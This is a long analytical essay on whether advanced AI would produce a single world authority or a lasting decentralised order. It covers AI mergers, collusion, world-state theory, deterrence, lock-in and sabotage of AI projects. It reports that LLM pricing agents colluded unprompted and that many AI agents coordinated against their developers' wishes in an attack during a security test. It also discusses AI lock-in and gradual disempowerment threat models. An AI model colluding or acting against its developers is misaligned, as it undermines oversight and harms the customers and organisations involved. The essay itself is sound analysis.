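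Suppose one AI wants to build hospitals and another wants to build telescopes. Each has 100 units of resources but spends 30 guarding against the other, which leaves 70 for its own project. If they merged, they could stop guarding and spend all 200. Let *h* be the amount spent on hospitals and *s* the amount spent on telescopes. The new system maximises

w × √h + (1 − w) × √s

where *w* is the weight on hospitals. The square roots mean that each extra hospital or telescope counts for less than the one before.

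If *w*, the weight on hospitals, is 0.5, each project gets 100 units and both of the original AIs do better than before. If *w* is 0.6, hospitals get about 138 units and telescopes about 62, so the telescope builder would have done better alone. Both gain only if *w* is between about 0.42 and 0.58, and within that range the hospital builder wants a higher *w* and the telescope builder a lower one. If each additional hospital or telescope were worth as much as the last, even a weight of 0.51 would send all 200 units to hospitals, and the two AIs would have to agree on a fixed split instead.

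Before merging, each AI would need to know that the new system had the agreed goal. This would be easy to check if goals were written as a formula, but a present-day AI model's goals, as far as it has any, are spread across billions of weights, and nobody can reliably read them. Building the new system jointly would help, because the two AIs could inspect one new design instead of each other. They would also have reason to state their goals honestly, since the new system would pursue whatever they stated. But each could still gain by exaggerating how well it would do alone, because the new system would give more priority to the goals of an AI with a better alternative to merging.

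The handover is also difficult. Suppose the hospital builder would have a 90% chance of winning a war. The two could avoid the damage of fighting by rolling a ten-sided die and giving everything to the telescope builder if it landed on one. But if the hospital builder kept its weapons, it could lose the roll and attack anyway. The telescope builder's chance of surviving would then fall from one in ten to one in a hundred. A completed merger removes this danger because no separate hospital builder would remain to break the deal.

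Until then, whoever hands over first has no protection if the other cheats. They could transfer their resources in ten equal steps, so a cheat could take at most 10 units at a time. That would be safe enough for trading partners, but not if a 10-unit advantage were enough to win a war.

### One joint system or two compatible ones?

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges doubts that greater intelligence would be enough for AI systems to strike such deals. Two systems that both want to avoid a war can still disagree about what counts as a fair split, as the hospital and telescope builders do over *w*. They could look for a fair rule to settle this, but each rule favours one side, so they would have to bargain over the rule. One of them may also have committed to rejecting unfair offers, to stop others from exploiting it.

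Torges therefore wants AI developers to settle the matter before their systems become powerful. They should find it easier to agree on a rule while they don't yet know which one would favour them. They could either give their separate systems compatible ways of bargaining or build one joint system. He prefers the joint system because its parts wouldn't need to bargain with each other and the developers would find it harder to back out.

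Torges suspects that most developers would make their systems compatible rather than build one jointly, because compatibility is easier to maintain. Once two systems use the same bargaining rule, neither gains by changing it alone, just as a driver gains nothing by switching to the other side of the road. A joint project, however, needs managers, shared offices and a way to settle disputes. Torges knew of no case of organisations merging purely to solve this kind of coordination problem. Countries built the CERN particle physics laboratory and the International Space Station together mainly to share costs and expertise. He is more hopeful about a joint system if there are only a few private developers and they understand what is at stake, but he thinks rival national projects would be much more reluctant.

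Of his two options, compatible systems would let a decentralised order continue with fewer wars. A joint system could become a singleton, but only if it included every developer strong enough to challenge it.

### Acting together without merging

Separate companies can also act like one company while remaining rivals. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day by charging a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $20 a day until the other notices and cuts its price too. After that, each earns $2 a day.

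Over a 30-day season, undercutting a rival shop pays only if the rival takes more than about 13 days to respond. If an AI agent checks prices every minute, the shop that undercuts gains less than a cent and then loses $8 a day. Both shops therefore keep their prices high, even if they never communicate. Each still wants the other's customers and would undercut if it could do so secretly.

Separate actors can start to coordinate without anyone intending it. In 2024, the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran a simulation in which agents built on large language models set prices for a few competing firms. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Collusion would probably be harder with more sellers, because each would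 have more customers to gain by undercutting the rest.

AI agents can also coordinate against their developers' wishes on a much larger scale. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents did so when they joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security test.

Companies that rent the same AI model may find collusion especially easy, since two copies given similar facts are likely to reach similar conclusions. Price-fixing laws may not prevent this, because they generally punish agreements between competitors, and two programs may learn to match each other's prices without an agreement. But this kind of collusion only raises prices. It gives the companies no military power, and any of them can still leave when it sees a better opportunity.

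### Limits on a merged organisation

Copies of one model share its weaknesses. Suppose three systems each miss 10% of fraudulent payments. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss one fraud in a thousand, but if they are copies with the same blind spot, all three miss one in ten. An organisation run by copies would also be easier to attack, because a trick that fooled one would probably fool them all. Its owner could use several different models instead, but would then have to coordinate systems that might not share goals.

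Dai's argument works best when every AI is loyal to the same person, because owners may disagree even if their AI workers don't. If five founders each own a fifth of a company, perfectly loyal workers still need to know which founder to obey when the founders disagree. A country would have the same problem on a much larger scale, and one way to end the disagreements would be to let one person rule.

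Distance does little to limit a merged organisation on Earth. Millidge estimates that a mind able to wait minutes or hours for its parts to reply could extend across the inner solar system. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so a message and its reply would take over eight years. Settlements around other stars would have to govern themselves for long periods, and each could become a separate singleton.

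Competition law may matter sooner. Shah pointed out that governments already stop companies from becoming too powerful and saw no strong reason for that to change. Dai replied that American law bans mergers that substantially reduce competition, but two monopolies in different industries don't compete with each other. Shah guessed that regulators would apply the spirit of the law and block such a merger anyway, though neither he nor Dai claimed to be an expert. Torges adds that competition law could also restrict agreements between AI developers, including the ones he recommends.

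Dai expects large companies to become less wasteful than they are now. If countries with merged economies then start to pull ahead, he expects governments to become less willing to enforce these laws. Shah replied that inefficient countries don't disappear, and that their voters may care about things other than growth. Dai also called the history of his theory a warning, because many Western intellectuals once expected the Soviet Union's planned economy to win.

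### Is a web of firms already one superorganism?

Millidge thinks the difference between one giant firm and many cooperating ones disappears when coordination is easy enough. He argues that if firms could deal with each other at almost no cost, their actions would be so closely related that they would form a single higher-level agent, just as a body can be described as an economy of cells or as one animal. People already worry about a mild version of this, because index funds that own shares in many competing companies may weaken those companies' reasons to compete.

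Actors can behave in closely related ways without being under common control. In an arms race, two countries' military budgets rise together because the countries are enemies. A thousand farmers may all plant wheat when its price goes up, although none of them controls what the others plant. A singleton needs an agency that can prevent threats to its rule and control its domain, and neither the farmers nor the two countries have one.

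A body's cells are held together by more than trade. Nearly all of them carry the same genes, most can't survive outside the body, and the immune system kills many of those that start to multiply at the body's expense. Cancer occurs when this control fails. Firms with different owners can keep their own profits, change partners and arm themselves. To resemble a body, they would need common goals or some way to stop individual firms from breaking away.

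Easy coordination could let separate firms form a singleton. Suppose every firm promised to stop trading with any firm that built weapons or broke this promise. If all of them could detect violations and none could survive alone, the arrangement might enforce itself without a ruler, like the moral code in Bostrom's definition. If it also covered enough of what mattered, the firms together would be a singleton.

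Millidge's claim is therefore more plausible if "transaction costs" include the cost of enforcing agreements. If enforcing any agreement against any member cost nothing, the group would already have much of the power that a singleton needs. But this assumes that the hardest problem, enforcement, has been solved. AI agents seem likeliest to make searching and haggling easier first, which would leave the firms' owners free to defy one another.

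Millidge also considers why a civilisation of AI minds might stay divided. Some minds might value their independence even when it made them poorer, and others might join forces against any mind that became too dominant. He doubts either would last, because merged minds might outcompete independent ones and very powerful minds might have few weaknesses to exploit.

People outside such a web might not care much whether it counted as a singleton. *AGIs as collectives*, an online essay, remarks that no individual human was clever enough to take the world from the chimpanzees. Millions of humans did it by learning from each other. Chimpanzees lost their forests even though humans never had a common ruler and fought many wars among themselves.

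## Would a decentralised order last?

Even if advanced AI at first left many powers independent, they might not stay that way. Small communities have been merging into larger ones for thousands of years, and some writers expect this to continue until one authority governs the whole Earth. Some also think that independent powers cannot deal with certain dangers, such as arms races, and will eventually have to accept a common authority or suffer a catastrophe.

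### From half a million villages to 193 states

Bostrom bases his forecast of a singleton partly on a historical trend towards larger forms of social organisation. People once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added regional alliances and international bodies. He cites *Nonzero* (1999) by the journalist Robert Wright, who argued that new technology keeps creating ways for strangers to gain by cooperating, and that people form larger organisations to secure those gains.

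In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that about half a million independent political units existed around 1500 BC, most of them single villages. By 2005 there were 193. The first figure is a rough guess, because nobody counted villages at the time. On these numbers, the total has halved about 11 times in 3,500 years, or about once every 310 years. At that pace, going from 193 to one would take roughly another 2,300 years. But the pace hasn't been steady. *Upward Sweeps of Empire and City Growth* identifies five periods in which the largest states grew rapidly, from ancient Akkad and Egypt to the modern colonial empires, amid cycles of growth and decline.

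Carneiro thinks villages merged because of war, but only where the losers had nowhere to go. In the Amazon, defeated villagers could clear another patch of forest, so villages stayed independent. The coastal valleys of Peru had desert on both sides, so losers had to stay and submit. Villages there became chiefdoms, and chiefdoms became kingdoms. Earth now has hardly any empty land for a defeated people to move to, so the same process could in principle continue until only one state was left. Settlements in space would again give the losers somewhere to go.

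A conqueror must also keep what it has conquered. In the chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, the paramount chief ruled through local chiefs he had defeated, and by 1560 one of them had stopped paying tribute. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia, replaced the chiefs he defeated with his brothers and sons. A ruler with AI officials could rely less on relatives, but would need a way to check the officials' loyalty, and nobody has one yet.

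### Is a world state inevitable?

The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argues that the trend has a definite end. By a world state he means one with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He thinks individuals and groups will struggle until others recognise them as equals. Meanwhile, rivalry between states makes weapons more destructive, so these struggles become too costly to settle by war. He describes five stages:

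1. States accept no limits on what they may do to each other.
2. They recognise each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars.
3. They settle disputes peacefully but have no duty to help a state that is attacked.
4. They defend each other, but any of them can withdraw.
5. They give a common authority the final say over the use of force.

Wendt considers the first four stages unstable. At the fourth, for instance, a state could leave and rearm, and weak states would still depend on the goodwill of strong ones. He admits that great powers have the least reason to take the final step, but he expects them to change their minds as destructive weapons spread to smaller states and armed groups.

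Wendt's world state could be quite limited. It could leave national armies in place and tell them when they may fight. In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015), he would also let countries keep control of taxes, schools and culture. Such an authority would meet the first part of Bostrom's definition of a singleton, because it could put down any challenge to its supremacy. It is less clear whether it would meet the second part, which concerns control, because Bostrom's examples of control include taxation.

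Wendt himself raises one of the best objections, which he takes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A state with nuclear weapons can retaliate after an attack, unlike a person in a lawless society, who can be killed in their sleep. The state may therefore prefer a tense stand-off to giving up its independence, as both sides did in the Cold War. Wendt replies that a stand-off doesn't satisfy the desire for recognition, but he doesn't show that this desire is strong enough to overcome a government's reluctance to disarm. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to calling a world state inevitable, because people could choose otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes Wendt as something of an outlier.

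The number of states has risen since 1945, mainly because colonies became independent. Wendt counts this as support for his theory, since people have to win recognition before they can freely join something larger. But if both a fall and a rise in the number of states support the theory, the number of states is a poor test of it. Wendt also asks why mergers would stop before one state was left. Economists' answer is that a larger country is better only up to a point.

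### Why aren't countries larger?

Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, counted 76 independent countries in 1946 and 193 in 2002. They argue that a larger population can share the cost of an army, courts and embassies, and its regions can help each other through recessions. But its people disagree more about what the government should do, and many of the same policies apply to all of them.

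Suppose that these shared services cost $36 billion a year, however many people use them. Suppose also that each extra million inhabitants makes policy a worse fit for everyone, at a cost of $10 a year per person. If a country has *N* million people, the yearly cost to each of them in dollars is

36,000/N + 10N

This is lowest at 60 million people, when each term is $600. The table shows how the best size changes.

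| Change | Best population |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 million |
| Shared services cost a quarter as much | 30 million |
| Disagreement costs a quarter as much | 120 million |
| A trade war costs each person $108,000/*N* | 120 million |

In the last row, the trade war costs each person $1,800 a year in a country of 60 million and $900 in a country of 120 million, because the larger country has a larger home market.

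Alesina and colleagues' model contains a formula for this last effect. If a country has a share *S* of the world economy, and *ω* measures how open trade is, from 0 for none to 1 for no barriers, the effective size of its market is

S + (1 − S) × ω

Without trade, a country that grows from 10% to 20% of the world doubles its market. If *ω* is 0.5, its market grows by only 9%, from 0.55 to 0.6, and if *ω* is 1, it doesn't grow at all. Open trade therefore lets small countries prosper. Singapore, with 3 million people, had the fastest growth in income per person of any country between 1960 and 1990. In *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, the same three economists found that the trade regime influenced when countries formed and broke apart.

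AI could change each part of this trade-off. AI officials, translators and judges could make shared services cheaper and small countries more practical. But if a country needed its own $100 billion data centres to be safe, shared costs would rise and small countries would need to merge or find a protector. AI could make disagreement less of a problem by helping people reach compromises or by tailoring public services to each household. Its effects on trade could favour either small or large countries, because robots might let a small country make more for itself, while export controls on chips would favour large blocs.

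None of these changes comes close to making a single country for the whole world the best size. In the example, the harm from disagreement would have to be about 18,000 times smaller for a country of 8 billion people to be the best size.

The calculation assumes that borders suit the people who live within them. Rulers often want more land than their subjects would choose, because they gain the power while their subjects live under unsuitable policies. AI surveillance could help such a ruler suppress disagreement without satisfying anyone. There are also fewer top-level powers than countries. Only nine of today's states have nuclear weapons, and many small states rely on a large ally, which may demand something in return.

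### Arms races and the race for space

Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to, such as arms races, which waste resources even if they never lead to war. He also worries that one state or small group could gain a decisive lead and take far more than its share. A singleton set up beforehand could distribute the gains more fairly, but only if the people who set it up wanted that and could keep control of it.

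Independent powers have used deterrence and treaties to manage arms races. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now, and states made these cuts without a higher authority over them. The end of the Cold War probably helped as much as the treaties did, and the remaining weapons could still destroy many countries.

Whether deterrence can last depends heavily on small differences in the yearly risk of nuclear war. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 63%, while at 0.1% a year it is about 10%. AI could reduce the risk by making treaties easier to verify, or increase it by helping one side find and destroy the other's weapons first.

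Economic growth may also help a decentralised order last. The economist Wim Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that if growth stops, one group can gain only at another's expense, which makes conflict more likely. He cites an estimate that a population shrinking by 1% a year would end world growth in 85 to 250 years. AI might prevent this if it could do the research that a larger population would have done.

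A race to settle space would be harder to manage. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson modelled settlers who compete to reach new star systems first. Those who arrive first can launch the next ships, so the frontier fills with groups that use as many resources as possible to get ahead and leave little behind. For example, a ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light takes 101 years to cover 100 light years. At 99.9%, it arrives 11 months earlier but needs about three and a half times as much energy. If the first to arrive gets the whole system, every group may use the extra energy without gaining a lead over the others.

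The rivals could avoid this waste by agreeing in advance who owns which stars. But they would have to stop violators before launch, because a ship would be hard to catch afterwards. That would be feasible if ships needed enormous launch sites that everyone could see, but much harder if a small probe could build everything else when it arrived. Deterrence works poorly against people who have already left, so the space race is probably a stronger case for a singleton than the arms race.

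### When a few people can destroy a great deal

Bostrom made another argument for stronger central authority in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could hardly have kept such common things away from everyone, and some people would have used the bomb.

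Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes in secret, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would do terrible things. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he considers what policing might require if it were, including everyone wearing a device that continuously records what they do.

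Deterrence is little help here, because some attackers don't mind dying. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. If each made an independent attempt and police had a 99.99% chance of stopping each one, it would still be more likely than not that at least one got through.

Dividing this work by territory makes it harder. Suppose 200 countries each have a 99% chance of preventing anyone on their soil from releasing a deadly engineered virus. If their failures are independent, the chance that all 200 succeed is only 13%. Krier's limited state doesn't solve this problem, because it would deal with such threats inside one country, and a virus released in another country can spread there.

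Several authorities with overlapping powers could do better than many that each guard a separate territory. The economist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared resources without handing them to a central government or private owners. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers graze only as many cows on the common pasture as they could feed over the winter, which neighbours could easily check. She and other scholars called a system with many centres of authority "polycentric". If a laboratory planned an experiment on a dangerous virus, its DNA supplier, its insurer and a public inspector could each have the right to stop it. Together they would miss far fewer dangerous projects than any one of them would alone, as long as they didn't all tend to miss the same ones.

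The checks have to apply everywhere, however, because a criminal would choose a country that lacked them. Ostrom's villagers also knew each other and could recover from a bad year of overgrazing, whereas people might not get the chance to learn from a first engineered pandemic.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should first develop technologies that help defenders, and speed up work on them. His examples include vaccines, air filters and software that is very hard to hack. If clean indoor air stops a virus from spreading, governments have less reason to monitor what people do at home. Buterin also thinks that strong defences help small communities stay independent, as mountains helped Switzerland.

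Developing defensive technology seems a better first response than watching everyone, because it is useful even if nobody ever invents a black ball. But it may not be enough. A city can filter its air but has no comparable protection against a nuclear bomb, and an attacker needs only one gap in the defences. If defence failed, the world would need policing that left attackers no safe places. States could in theory provide this by treaty, but each would have to accept much more inspection than states do now.

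### Competition that leaves people behind

Bostrom also warns that evolution may not favour what people value. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One reinvests all its profits and grows by 10% a year. The other spends a tenth of its profits on music, parks and holidays, and grows by 9%. After 100 years, the first company is 2.5 times the size of the second, and after 500 years it is 96 times the size. If growth became ten times faster, the 96-fold gap would take about 50 years to develop. A singleton could change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing companies that spend nothing on such things.

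Separate states can also do this within their borders. They might fear falling behind, but a state with secure borders can survive being poorer than its neighbours. The pressure to keep up is strongest when slower growth also means losing the next war, so defensive technology would help here as well.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence even if no AI system tried to seize power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, a government loses less by neglecting its citizens. Companies and states also have a reason to replace people before their rivals do. Changes in one area can speed up changes in another. A company that employs almost nobody could use its profits to lobby for laws that favour its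 AI systems, and AI-written news could persuade voters to accept those laws.

Markets and states could remain decentralised throughout this process. Naudé describes the blogger Scott Alexander's idea of an economy in which AI-run companies employ only robots and belong to other AI-run companies. Like Dai, Naudé thinks such companies could merge into one that ran the whole economy. He contrasts this with Hanson's imagined economy of brain emulations, in which billions of copied minds compete and output doubles every month. Neither economy needs human workers. In 2022, Naudé called all of this science fiction because AI was good only at narrow tasks. That reason is weaker now that AI models are more general.

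One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people could still own investments after their labour stopped being useful. In Hanson's scenario, most humans live comfortably on their investments. Owning shares would protect people only as long as the law upheld their ownership. Many people own almost nothing, and they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes or their labour.

AI advisers might also help people notice what was happening and organise against it. This is plausible if the advisers are loyal and people act before losing their influence. But knowing about a race isn't enough to stop it. A general may understand that replacing officers with machines weakens democratic control, and still do it because the enemy's machines react faster.

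Voters could also insist on keeping people in important positions and accept the drawbacks. This is easiest while governments still need their votes and work, which is a reason to settle such rules early. A singleton could impose the rules on everyone at once, but it wouldn't need human workers any more than competing states would, so people would still need some power over it to make it serve them.

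### No rival to correct it

Bostrom points out that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. This doesn't necessarily mean more people live under bad governments. If every government has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny, then on average 10% of people live under one, whether there is one government or ten of equal size. But when there are ten, the other governments can help to end a tyranny.

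A country with ruinous policies falls behind its competitors. Its people can leave, and those who stay can see that life is better elsewhere. In 1989, thousands of East Germans escaped to the West through Hungary, and the next year East Germany ceased to exist. Better technology can also enter from abroad, or other states can invade. Under a bad singleton, none of this would happen. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by preserving different kinds of society, but those societies would survive only as long as the singleton allowed them to.

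In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan studied what has ended totalitarian rule. He emphasised succession, because the Soviet Union and China both became less extreme after Stalin and Mao died and less committed leaders took over. People could also compare their lives with those in free countries. Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more at 5%. He raised this to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number did not fall. These are guesses, but they reflect how much protection he thought independent countries provide.

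AI could remove the problem of succession. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a sufficiently powerful institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. The goals of human institutions drift because members die and their successors reinterpret the rules. An AI system could store its goals digitally in many places and correct errors by comparing the copies. If each of three copies independently had a one in 1,000 chance of an error at the same point, a majority would be wrong there about three times in a million. When a new question arose, the institution could also restart an old copy of the AI to find out what the original would have done.

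Their conclusion is about what would be possible, and it requires that AI reliably pursues the goals its designers give it and that no outside power can destroy the institution. A group of states could in principle meet the second condition by creating the institution together, so lock-in does not require a dictator. A treaty that AI systems enforced forever could lock in a division of the world, including whatever tyrannies existed when the states signed it.

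Lock-in also changes how much weight to put on the historical trend. Suppose that in any century, a decentralised world has a 10% chance of becoming a singleton, and a singleton has a 10% chance of breaking up. Over a very long time, the world would spend about half its centuries in each condition. If AI cut the chance of a break-up to 0.1%, the world would spend about 99% of its centuries under a singleton, even though singletons were no more likely to form than before. Every large empire eventually shrank or broke apart, and AI might make a singleton the usual condition of the world mainly by preventing that.

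By the same arithmetic, a decentralised order could also last. If defensive technology and treaties reduced the chance of a singleton forming to 0.1% a century as well, the two conditions would again be equally common in the long run, and each would typically last about 100,000 years.

### Sharing power without splitting government

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues for spreading power widely while keeping a government that can make people contribute to shared goals. A *moral public good* is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Most people care about it a little, but nobody cares enough to pay for it alone.

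In the article's main example, the world has $100 trillion to spend. Once their basic needs are met, people can spend money on personal projects, such as simulations of themselves, or on a shared good, such as new civilisations full of happy people. Each person values a dollar spent on their own projects 5 billion times as much as one spent on the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Personal projects | Shared good |
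|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people without an agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who all contribute | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If all 10 billion people agree to contribute, each gives up $1 of spending on personal projects for every $10 billion that goes to the shared good. Each gets back twice as much as they give up, by their own standards. If fewer than 5 billion people took part, the agreement would not be worth making.

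Each person would still prefer that others pay for the shared good. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs can fail because of one stubborn or careless person. If only 90% must sign, each person can hope to be among the other 10%. Advanced technology might even let people change their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, and then honestly refuse to pay for it. For these reasons, Forethought doubts that voluntary deals will be enough, however easy bargaining becomes, and prefers taxes that people vote for.

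The conclusion depends on what people want. If everyone always gives the same share of their income to moral causes, as many people roughly do now, neither sharing power nor coordinating it changes how much they give. Sharing power can reduce giving if people want $1,000 each for themselves before they care about anything else. A dictator then needs only $1,000 and can spend the rest on the shared good, while 10 billion people first spend $10 trillion on themselves. People may also agree on bad goals, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

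Forethought's proposal is compatible with either a world government or a relatively small number of governments that can tax their citizens. In the article's example, a country with 6 billion people would be large enough to make the agreement worthwhile. If people valued the shared good only a million times less than their own projects, a country with 2 million people would be large enough. The argument therefore counts much more against a world of tiny independent communities than against one of several large states.

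## What military and political steps would a singleton still require?

Even with capable AI, a world of several large states would become a singleton only if one authority could overrule the strongest of them. That authority might gain this power by conquest or threats, or the states might agree to create it. A small group could also use AI to seize one powerful state, but it would still have to deal with the others.

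### Turning a technical lead into control

AI might design a new weapon quickly, but factories must still build it and armed forces must learn to use it. Even a weapon that nobody else has may not be enough to create a singleton. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. It had few bombs at first, and its monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its grip on Eastern Europe, blockading West Berlin or building a bomb of its own.

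Bostrom suggests that an agency with a decisive lead could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies that matter for its security. To do so, it would have to know what was happening in laboratories and factories all over the world, including those that governments were trying to hide.

Occupying hostile countries would take a huge force. By one rule of thumb, keeping order takes about 20 soldiers or police officers for every 1,000 inhabitants. For China that comes to 28 million, more than all the soldiers now on active duty worldwide. Drones and automated surveillance could greatly reduce the number needed. A conqueror could instead leave foreign governments in place and threaten to destroy any that disobeyed, but this would work only against governments that can't make a comparable threat in return.

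### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear weapons let a poorer state make such a threat against a much richer one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discuss whether AI could change this. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited power over Russia on the matters Russia cares about most. Russia is protected by its *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one.

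An attacker could try to destroy the whole arsenal at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Submarines are the hardest targets. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. To find them, AI could combine sonar with magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls and satellite radar that detects faint wakes. But the search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. A defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

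An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each target has a 90% chance of destroying all of an enemy's 10 submarines. If the enemy also has 100 missile trucks, the chance of destroying everything falls to 33%. If one submarine survives and fires 200 warheads at defences that stop 99% of them, two get through on average.

But the failures might not be independent. If one new kind of sensor could find every submarine and truck, the attacker's chances would depend mostly on whether that sensor worked, however many targets there were. The attacker's leader would also have to trust the sensor, though nobody could rehearse the full attack. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept without question an AI system's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

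pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, makes the opposite case. AI-assisted research could improve detection, missile accuracy and missile defence together. More accurate missiles would kill fewer civilians, which could make an attack politically easier. Better defences would let the attacker miss a few targets. If only five warheads survived, a defence that stopped 90% of them would have a 59% chance of stopping all five.

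Much depends on whether the defender has time to respond. The United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but the Soviet Union had years to adapt. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. Fearon's view seems more likely than not to be right if AI improves over years, but if AI compresses decades of weapons research into a few months, rivals might not have time to install any countermeasures.

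### When waiting looks dangerous

A first strike doesn't need to be certain of success to become tempting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when one is worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of mounting it. If a safe stand-off counts as zero, the strike is worthwhile only if success is worth more than

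V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. To justify a first strike, success must be worth more than 1,020 if the chance of disarming the enemy is 50%, more than 122 if it is 90%, and more than about 20 if it is 99%. AI could therefore weaken deterrence considerably before it made a first strike safe.

The paper contrasts this stand-off with a race to AGI, in which it assumes the winner dominates everyone else and the loser can't retaliate. Under that assumption, waiting offers no safety. But if the loser's submarines survive, it can still launch a second strike, and coming second is much less dangerous.

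A government might attack even on poor odds if it feared that waiting would be worse. Suppose a strike has a 50% chance of a success worth 100, and expected losses of 510. Its expected value is 50 − 510, or −460, so a government that felt safe would not attack. But a government that valued being conquered at −800 would do better, by its own estimate, to attack if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that waiting carried more than about a 58% chance of conquest.

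An attempt to create a singleton could cause a nuclear war even if it had no chance of succeeding. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future*, calls this problem first-strike instability. It argues that the danger exists even if AGI is impossible, as long as governments believe somebody is about to use it to take over the world. Sethi (2026) makes a similar point about submarines and mobile missiles, arguing that the fear of losing them could destabilise a crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that governments can't count an enemy's AI capabilities as they count its missiles, so both sides may expect to win. A state that felt it was losing ground might also automate its decision to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.

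### Sabotage before anyone wins

A threatened government could attack a rival's AI project and leave its nuclear forces alone. In 2025, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang based *Superintelligence Strategy* on this idea. They expect states to sabotage any project that seems about to give a rival supremacy, first by covertly interfering with training and, if necessary, by physically damaging data centres. If every state knows this, perhaps none will dare to seek supremacy. They call this condition *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM.

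Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such sabotage is already feasible because the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, security at most AI companies is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile. They want states to say in advance what would provoke them, above all a fleet of AI systems that designs its successors without human help. States would then escalate in steps, so that a rival would have several chances to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a way to gain some years to build an inspection system.

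Other researchers doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Suppose a state gets nothing from its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it. Even with a 70% chance of sabotage, it does better to carry on, because it still has a 30% chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting the project would be costly and slow it down, and that a state would expect harsher punishment if it ignored repeated warnings. The prospect of later punishment would deter a state only if that punishment were severe and believable.

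Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks threats to attack a rival's AI projects are not credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also argues that neither could be sure when to act, because superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress.

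The strategy could also fail if AI development moved too fast. If AI systems took two weeks to design a superintelligent successor and a rival took four to notice and decide what to do, the rival would respond too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years.

MAIM also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep criminals from stealing their models, but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile attacks.

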